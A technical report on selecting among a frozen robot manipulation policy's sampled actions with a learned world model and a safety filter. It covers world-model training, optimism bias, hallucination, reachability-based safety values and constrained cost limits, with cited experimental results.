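# Adjusting a frozen policy at deployment with imagined rollouts and a safety filter

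## What the method does and the parts it needs

A policy, in robotics and machine learning, is a trained model that maps observations to actions. The usual way to change how a policy acts is to train it further, which takes data and time and changes the weights (the numbers set during training) that all its skills depend on. Another way is to leave the weights alone and choose among the policy's possible actions as it runs. The system draws several actions from the policy, uses a second learned model to predict where each would lead, discards those whose predicted outcome breaks a safety condition, and executes the best of the rest. This technique has no settled name. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) calls the general pattern decision-time selection, while papers on single systems use the terms inference-time enhancement or policy steering. Most of the evidence comes from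 robot arms that handle objects.

### The policy

For a robot arm, an observation is typically a set of camera images plus the positions of the joints. An action is a short list of numbers. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), it has seven: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Recent manipulation policies usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions produced at once, rather than a single action. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, trained a two-armed robot to output chunks for jobs such as slotting a battery, where a policy's small errors can compound from step to step. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, uses a typical chunk size of ten actions, which cover half a second of motion.

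The method needs a policy that can give different chunks for the same observation. A diffusion policy, which Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced, does this by construction. It starts from random numbers in the shape of an action chunk and removes noise from them step by step:

$$A^{j-1} = \alpha\left(A^{j} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A^{j}, j) + \sigma z\right)$$

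Here $A^{j}$ is the chunk with $j$ denoising steps left, $O_t$ is the recent observations, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is a network that predicts the noise, $z$ is a little fresh random noise, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each step. Different starting noise can produce a different chunk. In Chi and colleagues' example, an arm that has to push a T-shaped block can go around it on the left or the right. The trained policy produces both routes across its samples and commits to one in each run.

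A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes a written instruction along with the images. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that cleans kitchens in homes absent from its training data. Told to put the dishes in the sink, it first outputs a subtask in words, such as picking up the plate, and then the chunk of motor commands for it. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it to imitate robot demonstrations, that is, by maximising

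$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, c)\right]$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is the demonstrated chunk, $o_t$ the observation and $c$ the instruction. A more recent model in the same series, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, present, has about five billion parameters and can operate an espresso machine without training specific to that task. Nothing in the imitation objective refers to safety. If the demonstrators now and then nudged a neighbouring cup, a chunk that nudges the cup scores well.

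### The world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from the current situation and a proposed action sequence. Given a picture of a mug beside a plate and ten commands that move the gripper towards the plate, it predicts where the mug will be half a second later, and its prediction should change if the commands do. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies models by function, so it doesn't count a network that only scores how good an action looks as a world model. Such a network is a value function or critic, because it doesn't model how the scene changes.

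The forecast may consist of images, but many world models use a latent state, a compact internal vector that represents the situation. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) describes an arm that moves balls from one bin to another. An encoder network combines the camera image, joint angles and gripper position into the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined rollout, a predicted trajectory that the robot never executes. In the ball task, a rollout contains up to 16 future latent states, which may represent the gripper closing on a ball or missing it.

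Wu and colleagues train the policy on these rollouts, which changes its weights. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes this from planning at decision time, where the system uses the rollouts to pick its next action, as the method in this report does.

### One decision from start to finish

A decision is one point at which the system queries the policy and commits to an action or chunk. It runs as follows.

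1. Record the current observation $o_t$.
2. Sample $K$ candidate chunks from the policy. One of them, usually the first, is the nominal action, which the robot would execute if there were no filter.
3. For each candidate $k$, let the world model predict the next $H$ states, $\hat s^{(k)}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat s^{(k)}_{t+H}$.
4. Apply a margin function $\ell$ to every predicted state. It is negative in failure states and positive outside them. Keep the lowest value, $m_k$.
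5. Drop every candidate whose $m_k$ lies below a threshold $\delta$.
6. Among those left, take the one with the highest predicted reward $R$, a score for progress on the task.
7. Execute the first $N$ actions of that chunk, with $N \le H$, and go back to the first step.

Steps 4 to 6 make up the selection rule:

$$k^\star = \arg\max_{k\,:\,m_k \ge \delta} R\big(\hat s^{(k)}\big), \qquad m_k = \min_{1 \le h \le H} \ell\big(\hat s^{(k)}_{t+h}\big)$$

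If no candidate passes, the system needs a fallback, a prepared behaviour such as stopping or retreating.

Bolla's safety limits show what a margin can look like. An episode counts as unsafe if the robot moves an object that is not part of the task by more than 5 mm, if a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, if a carried object tilts by more than 15 degrees, or if the arm collides with itself. Leave self-collision aside and express each of the other limits as the fraction of the allowance still unused, so that 2 mm of displacement gives 0.6 and 7 mm gives −0.4. The margin of a state is then the smallest of the three fractions. With invented numbers for four candidates:

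| Candidate | Largest displacement | Peak force | Largest tilt | Lowest margin | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nominal) | 7 mm | 60 N | 4° | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4.8 mm | 90 N | 3° | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 mm | 110 N | 6° | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 mm | 40 N | 3° | 0.80 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the first two candidates are rejected and the robot executes candidate 3. With a threshold of zero, it would execute candidate 2, which comes within a fifth of a millimetre of a violation. That would be risky given the ordinary errors of any world model. With a threshold of 0.5, only candidate 4 is left, and the robot gives up a good deal of predicted progress. The rule rejects any candidate whose margin is below the threshold, however high its predicted reward.

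Published systems vary the steps. Bolla's filter first rolls out only the nominal chunk and executes it if the prediction contains no violation. Otherwise, it rolls out the other 15 candidates and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations, without a separate reward. This saves computation and leaves the policy undisturbed most of the time. *WAtcher* (2026) replaces the hand-written margin with a trained network that reads the predicted camera frames and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Before running the world model, the design in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) discards chunks that would break joint limits, which avoids needless rollouts. In its division of labour, the source of candidates has to supply at least one good action, and the world model has to find it.

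In step 7, called receding-horizon control, the robot executes only the beginning of a plan and then plans again from a new observation. Bolla's robot executes five of its ten actions, a quarter of a second of motion, before the next decision. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a system that plans robot motions with a latent world model, executes only the first action of each plan. Executing fewer actions at a time lets the robot react sooner to a slipping object but requires more decisions per second. Executing only one can also reduce the performance of policies that output chunks of actions. *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) found that executing a sequence of actions generally improved performance by 10 to 20% on most tasks. The same study removed receding-horizon control from a diffusion policy on eight simulated tasks. Performance fell by about 15% on the seven long tasks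 and rose slightly on the short one, though a single task is weak evidence that removing it helps on short tasks in general.

Under receding-horizon control, the robot can replan before finishing a chunk, but the world model still rolls out all $H$ steps. The safety filter therefore errs towards caution, rejecting a candidate for a predicted collision at step nine even if the robot would have replanned after step five. However, $m_k$ does not capture collisions that become unavoidable within the chunk but happen after step $H$.

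### What "frozen" covers

A frozen policy is one whose weights do not change at deployment. Its outputs still vary because each query draws a new sample. The combined system of policy, world model and filter can also behave very differently from the policy alone. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate symbols for the offline policy and the online policy that results from selection.

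In Bolla's experiments on LIBERO-10, a simulated manipulation benchmark, π0.5 alone completed 70.5% of episodes without a safety violation. Adding the filter, with the same weights, raised this to 94.0% but lowered task success from 88.0% to 83.0%. The filter departed from the nominal chunk at only 4.9% of decisions. It used an exact copy of the simulator as its world model, which nobody has for a real kitchen, so the results show how much selection and fallbacks can change behaviour but give little evidence of what a learned model would achieve.

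Replacing even a few chunks also changes what the policy encounters afterwards. If the robot takes the policy's second-choice route around a mug, the next camera image may be one that the policy would never have reached alone, and its next samples may be better or worse as a result. Selection also can't help if every sample knocks over the mug, because it can only choose among the policy's samples. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026), which describes a system that switches between sampled chunks as the robot moves, acknowledges that its method creates no new recovery behaviours and can only bring out those already present in the samples.

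Only the policy is frozen. The builder can retrain or adjust the world model, the margin function and the threshold at any time.

### Two lines of work that meet here

The look-ahead comes from model predictive control, where a controller uses a model of the system to compare action sequences over a short horizon, executes the start of the best one and repeats. Finn and Levine (2016), in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, did this with a model learned from raw video. Ten arms made 50,000 random pushes at hundreds of objects, and a network learned to predict how the pixels would move. A user then marked a point on an object and where it should go. The program sampled action sequences, kept those most likely to bring the point there, and issued a new command about every 200 milliseconds, looking some 800 milliseconds ahead. On objects absent from training, the point ended an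 average of 2.52 pixels from its goal, compared with 3.19 for the best simple baseline and 5.10 at the start. Later systems predicted latent states instead of pixels. PlaNet planned this way from camera images, as Wang and colleagues recount, and *V-JEPA 2* does so on real arms, choosing the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to that of a goal image. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies how such models improve with more training computation. These planners search for actions without suggestions from a trained policy. Qi and colleagues' generative predictive control instead takes its candidates from a frozen diffusion policy and ranks them by predicted reward, with no safety test.

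The safety test comes from control engineering. A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine and passes, replaces or modifies each proposed action. Hobbs and colleagues (2021) discuss this idea as run time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter takes a car's state and any controller's steering and throttle command, and returns either the same command or a safer one. The filter must look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car speeding towards a wall breaks no rule until it is too late to brake. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) developed an early predictive filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical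 systems*, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on a prepared backup manoeuvre. Such filters can come with mathematical guarantees, but Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that the guarantees rest on assumptions about the model and that minor deviations can make the filter fail. This matters more when the model is a neural network trained on video. Latent safety filters, a recent branch, run the test on a world model's latent state despite this risk.

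### Reasons to leave the weights alone

A team may have to leave a policy frozen because another company hosts it and lets the team query it but not access its weights. Selection requires very little from the policy. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), which also compares candidates through a world model, requires only that the policy can produce several plausible chunks under the same conditions.

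Another reason to avoid fine-tuning by imitation is that it needs demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, and nobody may have recorded any for a new site or hazard. A world model can learn from undirected motion, as Finn and Levine's did from random pushes, but someone still has to collect that motion with a similar robot among similar objects.

Safety requirements can also change faster than anyone can retrain the policy. Bolla set the tilt limit at 15 degrees for most tasks and 30 degrees on LIBERO-10. With a filter that reads tilt from the predicted state, changing the limit means changing one number. The advantage is smaller when the safety test is itself a trained network, as in *WAtcher*, because a new definition of risk requires new labels and more training of the risk network, though not of the policy.

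Finally, a general policy has many skills that its owner may want to keep. In the first training phase of π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. Further training on a narrow set of safe demonstrations could weaken some of what the policy learned from other data, and the owner would have to retest every skill to find out which ones got worse. A filter leaves the policy unchanged, so switching the filter off restores the original behavior.

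## Training a world model on the actions the policy will propose

The policy stays fixed, but the world model needs training, and the first step is to decide what it will predict. The safety filter can only test quantities that the world model predicts or that another network can estimate from its predictions. Bolla's limits on displacement, tilt and contact force require object positions and forces, and many world models output neither.

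### What each kind of model lets a filter check

| World model | Prediction | What a filter can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional state | Positions, angles and speeds of listed objects | Distances, tilts and speeds, by formula | Leaves out every object not on the list |
| Recurrent latent state (Dreamer family) | One compact vector per step | Whatever a trained classifier can read from the vector | Hard for people to inspect |
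| Visual features (DINO-WM) | A grid of feature vectors, one per image patch | Similarity to a reference image, or a classifier's output | Contains no forces |
| Video diffusion | Future camera frames | Anything visible, through a detector or tracker | Slow, and can look right while being wrong |
| Exact simulator | The full physical state | Positions, contacts and forces | Needs an exact copy of the scene |

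With a low-dimensional state, the margin function can be written in one line of arithmetic. But if the state omits an object, such as a bottle, the world model can't predict that the arm will hit it.

Models in the Dreamer family, including DayDreamer's, carry a memory from step to step, so the state can still represent a mug hidden behind the gripper. They also have a decoder that turns latent states back into images, which is used mainly during training (Wang, Verghese and Schneider, 2025, *Latent Policy Steering with Embodiment-Agnostic Pretrained World Models*). DINO-WM (2024) instead predicts the grid of features that a pretrained vision network computes from an image. Each vector in such a grid describes one patch of the scene, so *MEND* (2026) can trace a prediction error to a region of the image.

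Video is the easiest output for a person to judge, but Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a model that predicts pixels may use capacity on texture and lighting. Resolution also matters. If an image 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each pixel is about 4.5 mm across, so an object that moves by Bolla's 5 mm limit shifts by roughly one pixel.

### From one-step prediction to rollouts

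The basic training objective is to predict the next state from a recorded state and action. With $z_t$ for the encoded observation and $f_\theta$ for the world model,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

If the encoder trains on this loss alone, it can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. Developers prevent this by also requiring the latent state to reconstruct the image, or by freezing the encoder before training on this loss.

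During one-step training, the input is always a real state. During a rollout, it is the model's own previous prediction, which is slightly off. Suppose that each step adds 1 mm of error to a mug's predicted position and enlarges the existing error by 20%. After ten steps, the error is about 26 mm, five times Bolla's limit. Multi-step training therefore runs the model on its own outputs and penalises the error at every step:

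$$\mathcal{L}_H = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\big\lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k}\big\rVert^2, \qquad \hat z_{t+k} = f_\theta(\hat z_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \quad \hat z_t = z_t$$

Training the model on its own predictions over $H$ steps teaches it to predict from slightly wrong inputs. This takes more memory and computation, because the gradient passes through $H$ copies of the network. At any horizon, squared error also favors the average of the possible outcomes. If a mug tips over in half of all cases, the prediction with the lowest error is a half-tipped mug. Generative models avoid this by sampling one possible future.

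A video diffusion model can generate a whole block of frames at once. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, train one to produce 32 frames from 32 actions. They mix the encoded future video $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ in proportion $\tau$, so that $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau\varepsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns the direction from video to noise:

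$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau \mid o_0, c, a_{1:H}) - (\varepsilon - x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Errors still build up when the system chains blocks to look further ahead. All these losses are averages over the recordings, so a model can score well on them and still be wrong about actions that are missing from the recordings.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

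In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a policy fails to pick up a cup in a simulator. Given the same start and actions, the world model predicts that the robot lifts the cup and pours out its contents.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias. They define it as the share of predictions that show success when the actions should cause failure. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and the proposed explanation is that a model trained on them splits its prediction into two factors:

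$$p(\hat v \mid o, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o, a)$$

The prior reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual adjusts it for the action taken. Suppose the prior odds of success are 95 to 5 and the action multiplies the odds of failure by four. The odds of success are then 95 to 20, so the model still gives success a probability of 83%.

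Yang and colleagues found the bias across the 12 model configurations they tested. Larger models did not reliably follow actions better, and realistic video was a poor sign of faithful prediction. These findings fit the explanation but don't establish the cause. Establishing it would require comparing versions of the same model trained on different data. Optimism is the worst kind of error for a safety filter because it leads the filter to pass unsafe candidates (false accepts).

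### How closely predictions follow actions

Chen and colleagues measured this with 1,750 queries across 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed manipulation. Each query gave the world model a starting observation and an action sequence, and the simulator ran the same actions from the same start to provide the correct outcome for comparison. Some queries repeated expert demonstrations. The others used expert actions from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, a learned policy's own actions, or samples from the wider range of feasible motion.

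A separate network then estimated the grippers' positions and rotations in both videos. On the simulator's videos, its estimates were off by an average of 3.28 mm and 1.42 degrees. The raw error is the average gap between the two estimated paths, with rotation converted to metres, after they are aligned to allow for small delays. The "gated" error replaces this value with a fixed penalty of 0.3 for any rollout with blurred images, jerky motion, a missing gripper or a broken arm. Across 40 clips, the raw error had a rank correlation of −0.83 with people's ratings of action agreement, so it matched human judgement fairly well.

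All six models trained only on expert demonstrations did worse on the other actions. Their raw path error rose by 10 to 35 mm. Even the smallest increase is twice Bolla's 5 mm limit, though the comparison is loose because the error is for the gripper and includes rotation. Their rate of visual failure rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points, and across all queries, 3.7% to 17.5% of their rollouts failed the visual checks. The study reports the size of the path error but not the share of rollouts that show the wrong motion.

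The correction, WorldSync, broadens the training data and adds two losses. One makes the video network's internal features predict how the grippers will move. The other uses pairs of recordings, A and B, that start identically but contain different actions, and trains the difference between the two predictions to match the real difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IE}} = \big\lVert (v_\theta^A - v_\theta^B) - (x_0^B - x_0^A) \big\rVert^2$$

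Both predictions start from the same noise, which cancels out, so only the effect of the actions remains. On a subset of the tasks (the paper gives their number as four in one place and ten in another), Chen and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time:

| Training | Gated error | Raw error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.0352 | 0.0314 |
| + samples of feasible motion | 0.0336 | 0.0282 |
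| + altered expert actions | 0.0330 | 0.0270 |
| + expert actions from other states | 0.0300 | 0.0242 |
| + the learned policy's actions | 0.0264 | 0.0204 |
| + both extra losses | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |

Among the data sources, the policy's own actions reduced error the most, which matters here because a filter evaluates such actions. However, the order in which the sources were added may have affected the size of each reduction. Broader data also reduced the error of all six other models. The error of DreamDojo, which was pretrained on 44,711 hours of human video, fell from 0.0313 to 0.0237 on the full test, close to the 0.0234 that WorldSync reached without robot pretraining. Data therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

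The model's accuracy also depends on how the action enters the network. Nine designs with the same video network and data had raw errors from 0.0137 to 0.0342. The best one uses the action to rescale and shift features inside every block of the network. Drawing the planned motion onto the camera image did no better than most of the other designs.

Chen and colleagues also retrained policies on imagined rollouts from WorldSync and, for comparison, from CtrlWorld, which they had trained on expert data.

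| Task | Initial success | With CtrlWorld | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a bin (simulated) | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Each rate on the four real tasks comes from 25 trials, so the lead in cup stacking is three trials. The comparison tests retraining rather than filtering, and it doesn't separate the effect of WorldSync's data from that of its method, but it suggests that more faithful predictions are more useful. An earlier attempt used CtrlWorld and screened the rollouts less, and two rounds of retraining cut a policy's success rate from 59% to 14%.

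### Hallucination as a gap in the data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, also trace the problem to data. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more out of training.

They found that a world model can hallucinate before it predicts anything. The encoder may represent an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data, so every rollout starts from the wrong scene. In the same way, it could leave an unfamiliar obstacle in a kitchen out of the state. Other hallucinations occur when the prediction hardly depends on the action, or when a long rollout drifts into an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong returning to play after a point.

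To predict where this happens, Hansen and Wang computed three signals that need no labels: how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded to an image and encoded again, how much the prediction still moves in the later denoising steps, and how much predictions from different random noise differ. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation with rollout quality of about 0.8 in absolute value. A per-task test used AUROC, the chance that a failing case scores higher than a sound one. The signals scored 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging rollouts, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. They were more useful for detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion alone.

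The evidence for "preventable" comes from two experiments. The first dealt with an imbalance in the training data. Every task had the same number of recordings, but their lengths ranged from 25 to 1,000 steps, so the 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the total and the 20 with the fewest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further on the same data, sampling every task equally, and rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity. The second experiment used the ten unseen tasks, where the model's rollouts were about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After fine-tuning on 50 trajectories per task, the rollouts beat that baseline by 2.7 decibels when the trajectories came from random actions, 3.0 when they came from actions chosen to provoke hallucination, and 3.9 when they came from human play.

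Better images didn't always lead to better decisions. Planning with the model scored 0.276 before fine-tuning and 0.362 after fine-tuning on expert or human data, but only 0.228 after fine-tuning on random actions and 0.163 on recordings in which the robot did nothing. These scores come from three episodes per task, and they don't measure the world model alone because the planner starts its search from an imitation policy. All the tasks were simulated, so it's unclear how much 50 trajectories would help in a real kitchen.

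### What to put in the training mixture

Hansen and Wang's dataset shows a usable way to collect training data for the world model. It combines expert behaviour with random actions, inaction, human play and expert actions that were deliberately scaled down, reversed, dropped or repeated. The behaviour often switches within an episode, so a stretch of noise takes the robot somewhere unusual and the expert then shows how to recover. Qi and colleagues likewise add random exploration to demonstrations when they train the world model for generative predictive control.

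For a frozen policy, the most relevant recordings are of that policy running, including its failures. In each round of their retraining experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the world model on 30 new rollouts, both successes and failures, mixed equally with older data so that the model would not lose what it had learned. Because failures are expensive on a real robot, they produced most of the unusual actions in simulation and added a small set of real demonstrations to keep the images realistic. They represented actions from both sources as changes in the gripper's position and rotation. After deployment, a team can also log predictions that a detector flags as hallucinated and use them for fine-tuning, an option that *MEND* includes.

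### When the target robot has little data

Recordings from other robots can help, but the same action numbers can produce different movements on different robots. Wang, Verghese and Schneider therefore pretrain the world model on optic flow (the motion of each pixel between frames) instead of actions, since a gripper and a human hand produce similar flow when lifting a cup. They then discard the part of the model that takes flow as input and fine-tune the rest on a few demonstrations with the target robot's own actions.

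Their method, Latent Policy Steering, selects among a policy's sampled plans by predicted value. The value network learns to favour states that lead to success and to penalise states that differ from those in the demonstrations. On three real tasks, with 20 trials each, the average success was:

| | 30 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| World model without pretraining | 58.3% | 71.7% |
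| Pretrained on 2,000 episodes from other robots | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Pretrained on one hour of human play | 68.3% | 80.0% |

The human recordings came from the same desk as the tests, which may explain why they gave slightly better results than the robot data. The method needs a fixed camera because camera movement would show up as flow.

A world model trained on too little data can make a policy perform worse than it does alone. In a simulated block-lifting task with 50 demonstrations, the policy alone succeeded 82.0% of the time. Selecting actions with a world model trained only on those demonstrations reduced this to 52.7%, while pretraining the world model raised it to 84.4%. These experiments measured task success, and the robot demonstrations contained no failures, so the results give little reason to trust such a model's predictions of accidents.

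### Checks before building the filter

The first check is whether the prediction changes when only the action changes. Take recordings that the model has not seen, measure the one-step error with the true actions, then exchange the actions among the recordings and measure it again:

$$\text{shuffle ratio} = \frac{\text{error with exchanged actions}}{\text{error with true actions}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the action makes no difference, and Hansen and Wang count anything below 1.1 as ignoring the action. Their model averaged 1.12 on unseen tasks before fine-tuning and 2.42 after fine-tuning on human play. Computing the ratio separately for moments of contact is useful because a model may predict the arm's motion correctly but the motion of a pushed mug incorrectly. Swapping actions between different tasks is an easy test to pass. A filter compares similar chunks from one policy, so a good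 ratio does not establish within-state ranking, the ability to order candidates by safety at the same state.

The other check is whether the model predicts known failures. Yang and colleagues alter a successful action sequence in a way that should cause a recognisable failure: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, an unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshoot on approach. A team building a safety filter should add sequences that break its own limits, such as knocking over a neighbouring cup, and confirm each outcome on the robot or in a simulator. It can then count how often the model predicts a harmless result. If that happens in none of 30 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The test set also needs the original successful sequences, because otherwise a model that predicted an accident every time would pass. Someone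 should also watch the predicted videos, since a model may show few false successes only because its images are too poor to recognise.

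## Defining what counts as unsafe

The selection rule rejects a candidate if the margin drops below a threshold at any point in its rollout. Developers also use three other safety conditions, which differ in how far ahead they protect the robot and in which accidents they fail to prevent.

| Safety condition | A candidate passes if | What it promises | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin along the rollout | Every predicted state has enough margin | No predicted failure within the horizon | Failures after the horizon, even unavoidable ones |
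| Safety value | The robot could still stay safe after executing it | A way to avoid failure from then on | Near misses, and errors in the learned value |
| Limit on expected cost | Its expected future cost is under the limit | Few violations on average | Violations in some episodes |
| Judgement by a vision-language model | The model answers that the predicted outcome is acceptable | Coverage of any rule that a person can put into words | Whatever the images hide or the model misjudges |

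Each promise holds only if the predictions are right.

### Why a short lookahead can pass every action

A cart moves at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 1.5 m away, and its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 2 \text{ m}$$

so a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose that the filter looks 0.5 s ahead. In that time the cart covers 1 m at constant speed, or 0.875 m with full braking. Both rollouts end short of the obstacle, so the filter passes both actions. Even if the cart brakes at once, it hits the obstacle a second later at 1 m/s.

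Replanning doesn't help. At constant speed, the filter first predicts contact when the cart is 1 m away, half the distance it needs.

A longer rollout would help, but it would have to cover the 2 s the cart takes to stop. At Bolla's rate of 20 actions per second, that is 40 predicted steps, four times the length of a chunk, with error building up at each one. It would also require an assumption about what the robot does after the chunk ends. The safety value is defined on the explicit assumption that the robot acts as safely as it can from then on.

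### The safety value and its equation

The safety value of a state is the worst margin that the robot will meet from there under the safest possible behaviour. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the standard definition from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. With $\pi$ for a way of behaving and $z_0 = z$,

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(z_t)$$

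If $V(z)$ is negative, failure has happened or will happen whatever the robot does.

To compute $V$, separate the present from the future:

$$\min_{t \ge 0} \ell(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \min_{t \ge 1} \ell(z_t)\Big\}$$

No behaviour can change the present margin $\ell(z)$, so the maximisation affects only the second term. After an action $a$ leads to the next state $z'$, the best achievable worst margin is $V(z')$ by definition. Choosing the best action therefore gives the Bellman equation for safety:

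$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

For the cart, let the margin be the distance to the obstacle, which turns negative if the cart runs past the obstacle's edge. Braking is the safest action, and with one-second steps the equation fills in the values from the last state backwards:

| State | Margin | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m past the edge, stopped | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| At the edge, 1 m/s | 0 | min{0, −0.5} = −0.5 |
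| 1.5 m away, 2 m/s | 1.5 | min{1.5, −0.5} = −0.5 |

The margin at the start is a comfortable 1.5 m, but the value is already negative. In the selection rule, the value belongs at the end of the rollout:

$$m_k = \min\Big\{\min_{1 \le h \le H} \ell\big(\hat s^{(k)}_{t+h}\big),\ V\big(\hat s^{(k)}_{t+H}\big)\Big\}$$

With an accurate value, even a short rollout is enough, because $V$ covers everything after it.

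Training a network on this equation runs into a difficulty. Take a cart parked for good 1 m from an obstacle. Its next state is the same state, so the equation reads $V = \min\{1, V\}$. The correct answer, 1, satisfies it, but so does −5. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the equation is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring different starting guesses together. Fisac and colleagues' 2019 remedy adds a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

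$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

For the parked cart, only $V = 1$ now satisfies the equation. One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If the episode ends, only the present margin counts.

The discount also makes the value too optimistic when danger lies ahead. For the moving cart, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives −0.255 instead of −0.5. With $\gamma = 0.6$ the value is +0.42, so a threshold of zero would accept a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) likewise warns that some discounted formulations change what the value means. The discounted value approaches the original as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so practitioners set $\gamma$ very close to 1.

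### Limits on expected cost

A Markov decision process describes a decision problem by its states, its actions, the probabilities of the next state and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c_t$, for example 1 when the robot breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

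If there is no discount and each episode ends at its first violation, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. A limit of $d = 0.05$ then allows a violation in one episode out of 20. It doesn't restrict where the violations happen. A robot that never knocks anything over in 90% of kitchens could do so on half its visits to the other 10% and still meet the limit.

Cumulative cost suits harm that adds up, such as wear on a joint. The safety value records only the worst moment, so ten equally hard knocks get the same score as one.

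A weaker alternative is a soft constraint, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each violation but sets no limit on violations. If success adds 1 to the reward and a violation subtracts 10, an action with a 5% risk of violation has an expected penalty of only 0.5, so it is still worth taking.

To filter single actions, a system can train a critic that estimates their future cost. One such method, SQRL, uses

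$$Q^{\text{risk}}(z,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q^{\text{risk}}(z',a')$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action. The result is roughly the probability of a violation, with distant violations counting for less.

### A safety value learned in imagination

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies the safety value to failures that are hard to write as a formula, such as sweets spilling from a bag. The paper calls the result a latent safety filter.

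Its margin function is a classifier on the world model's latent state. People mark recorded images as safe or failed, and the network $\ell$ learns to output positive numbers for the safe ones and negative numbers for the others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \kappa - \ell(z)\} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max\{0,\ \kappa + \ell(z)\}$$

The positive constant $\kappa$ stops the network from outputting zero everywhere. Each group has its own average, so rare failures count as much as common safe states.

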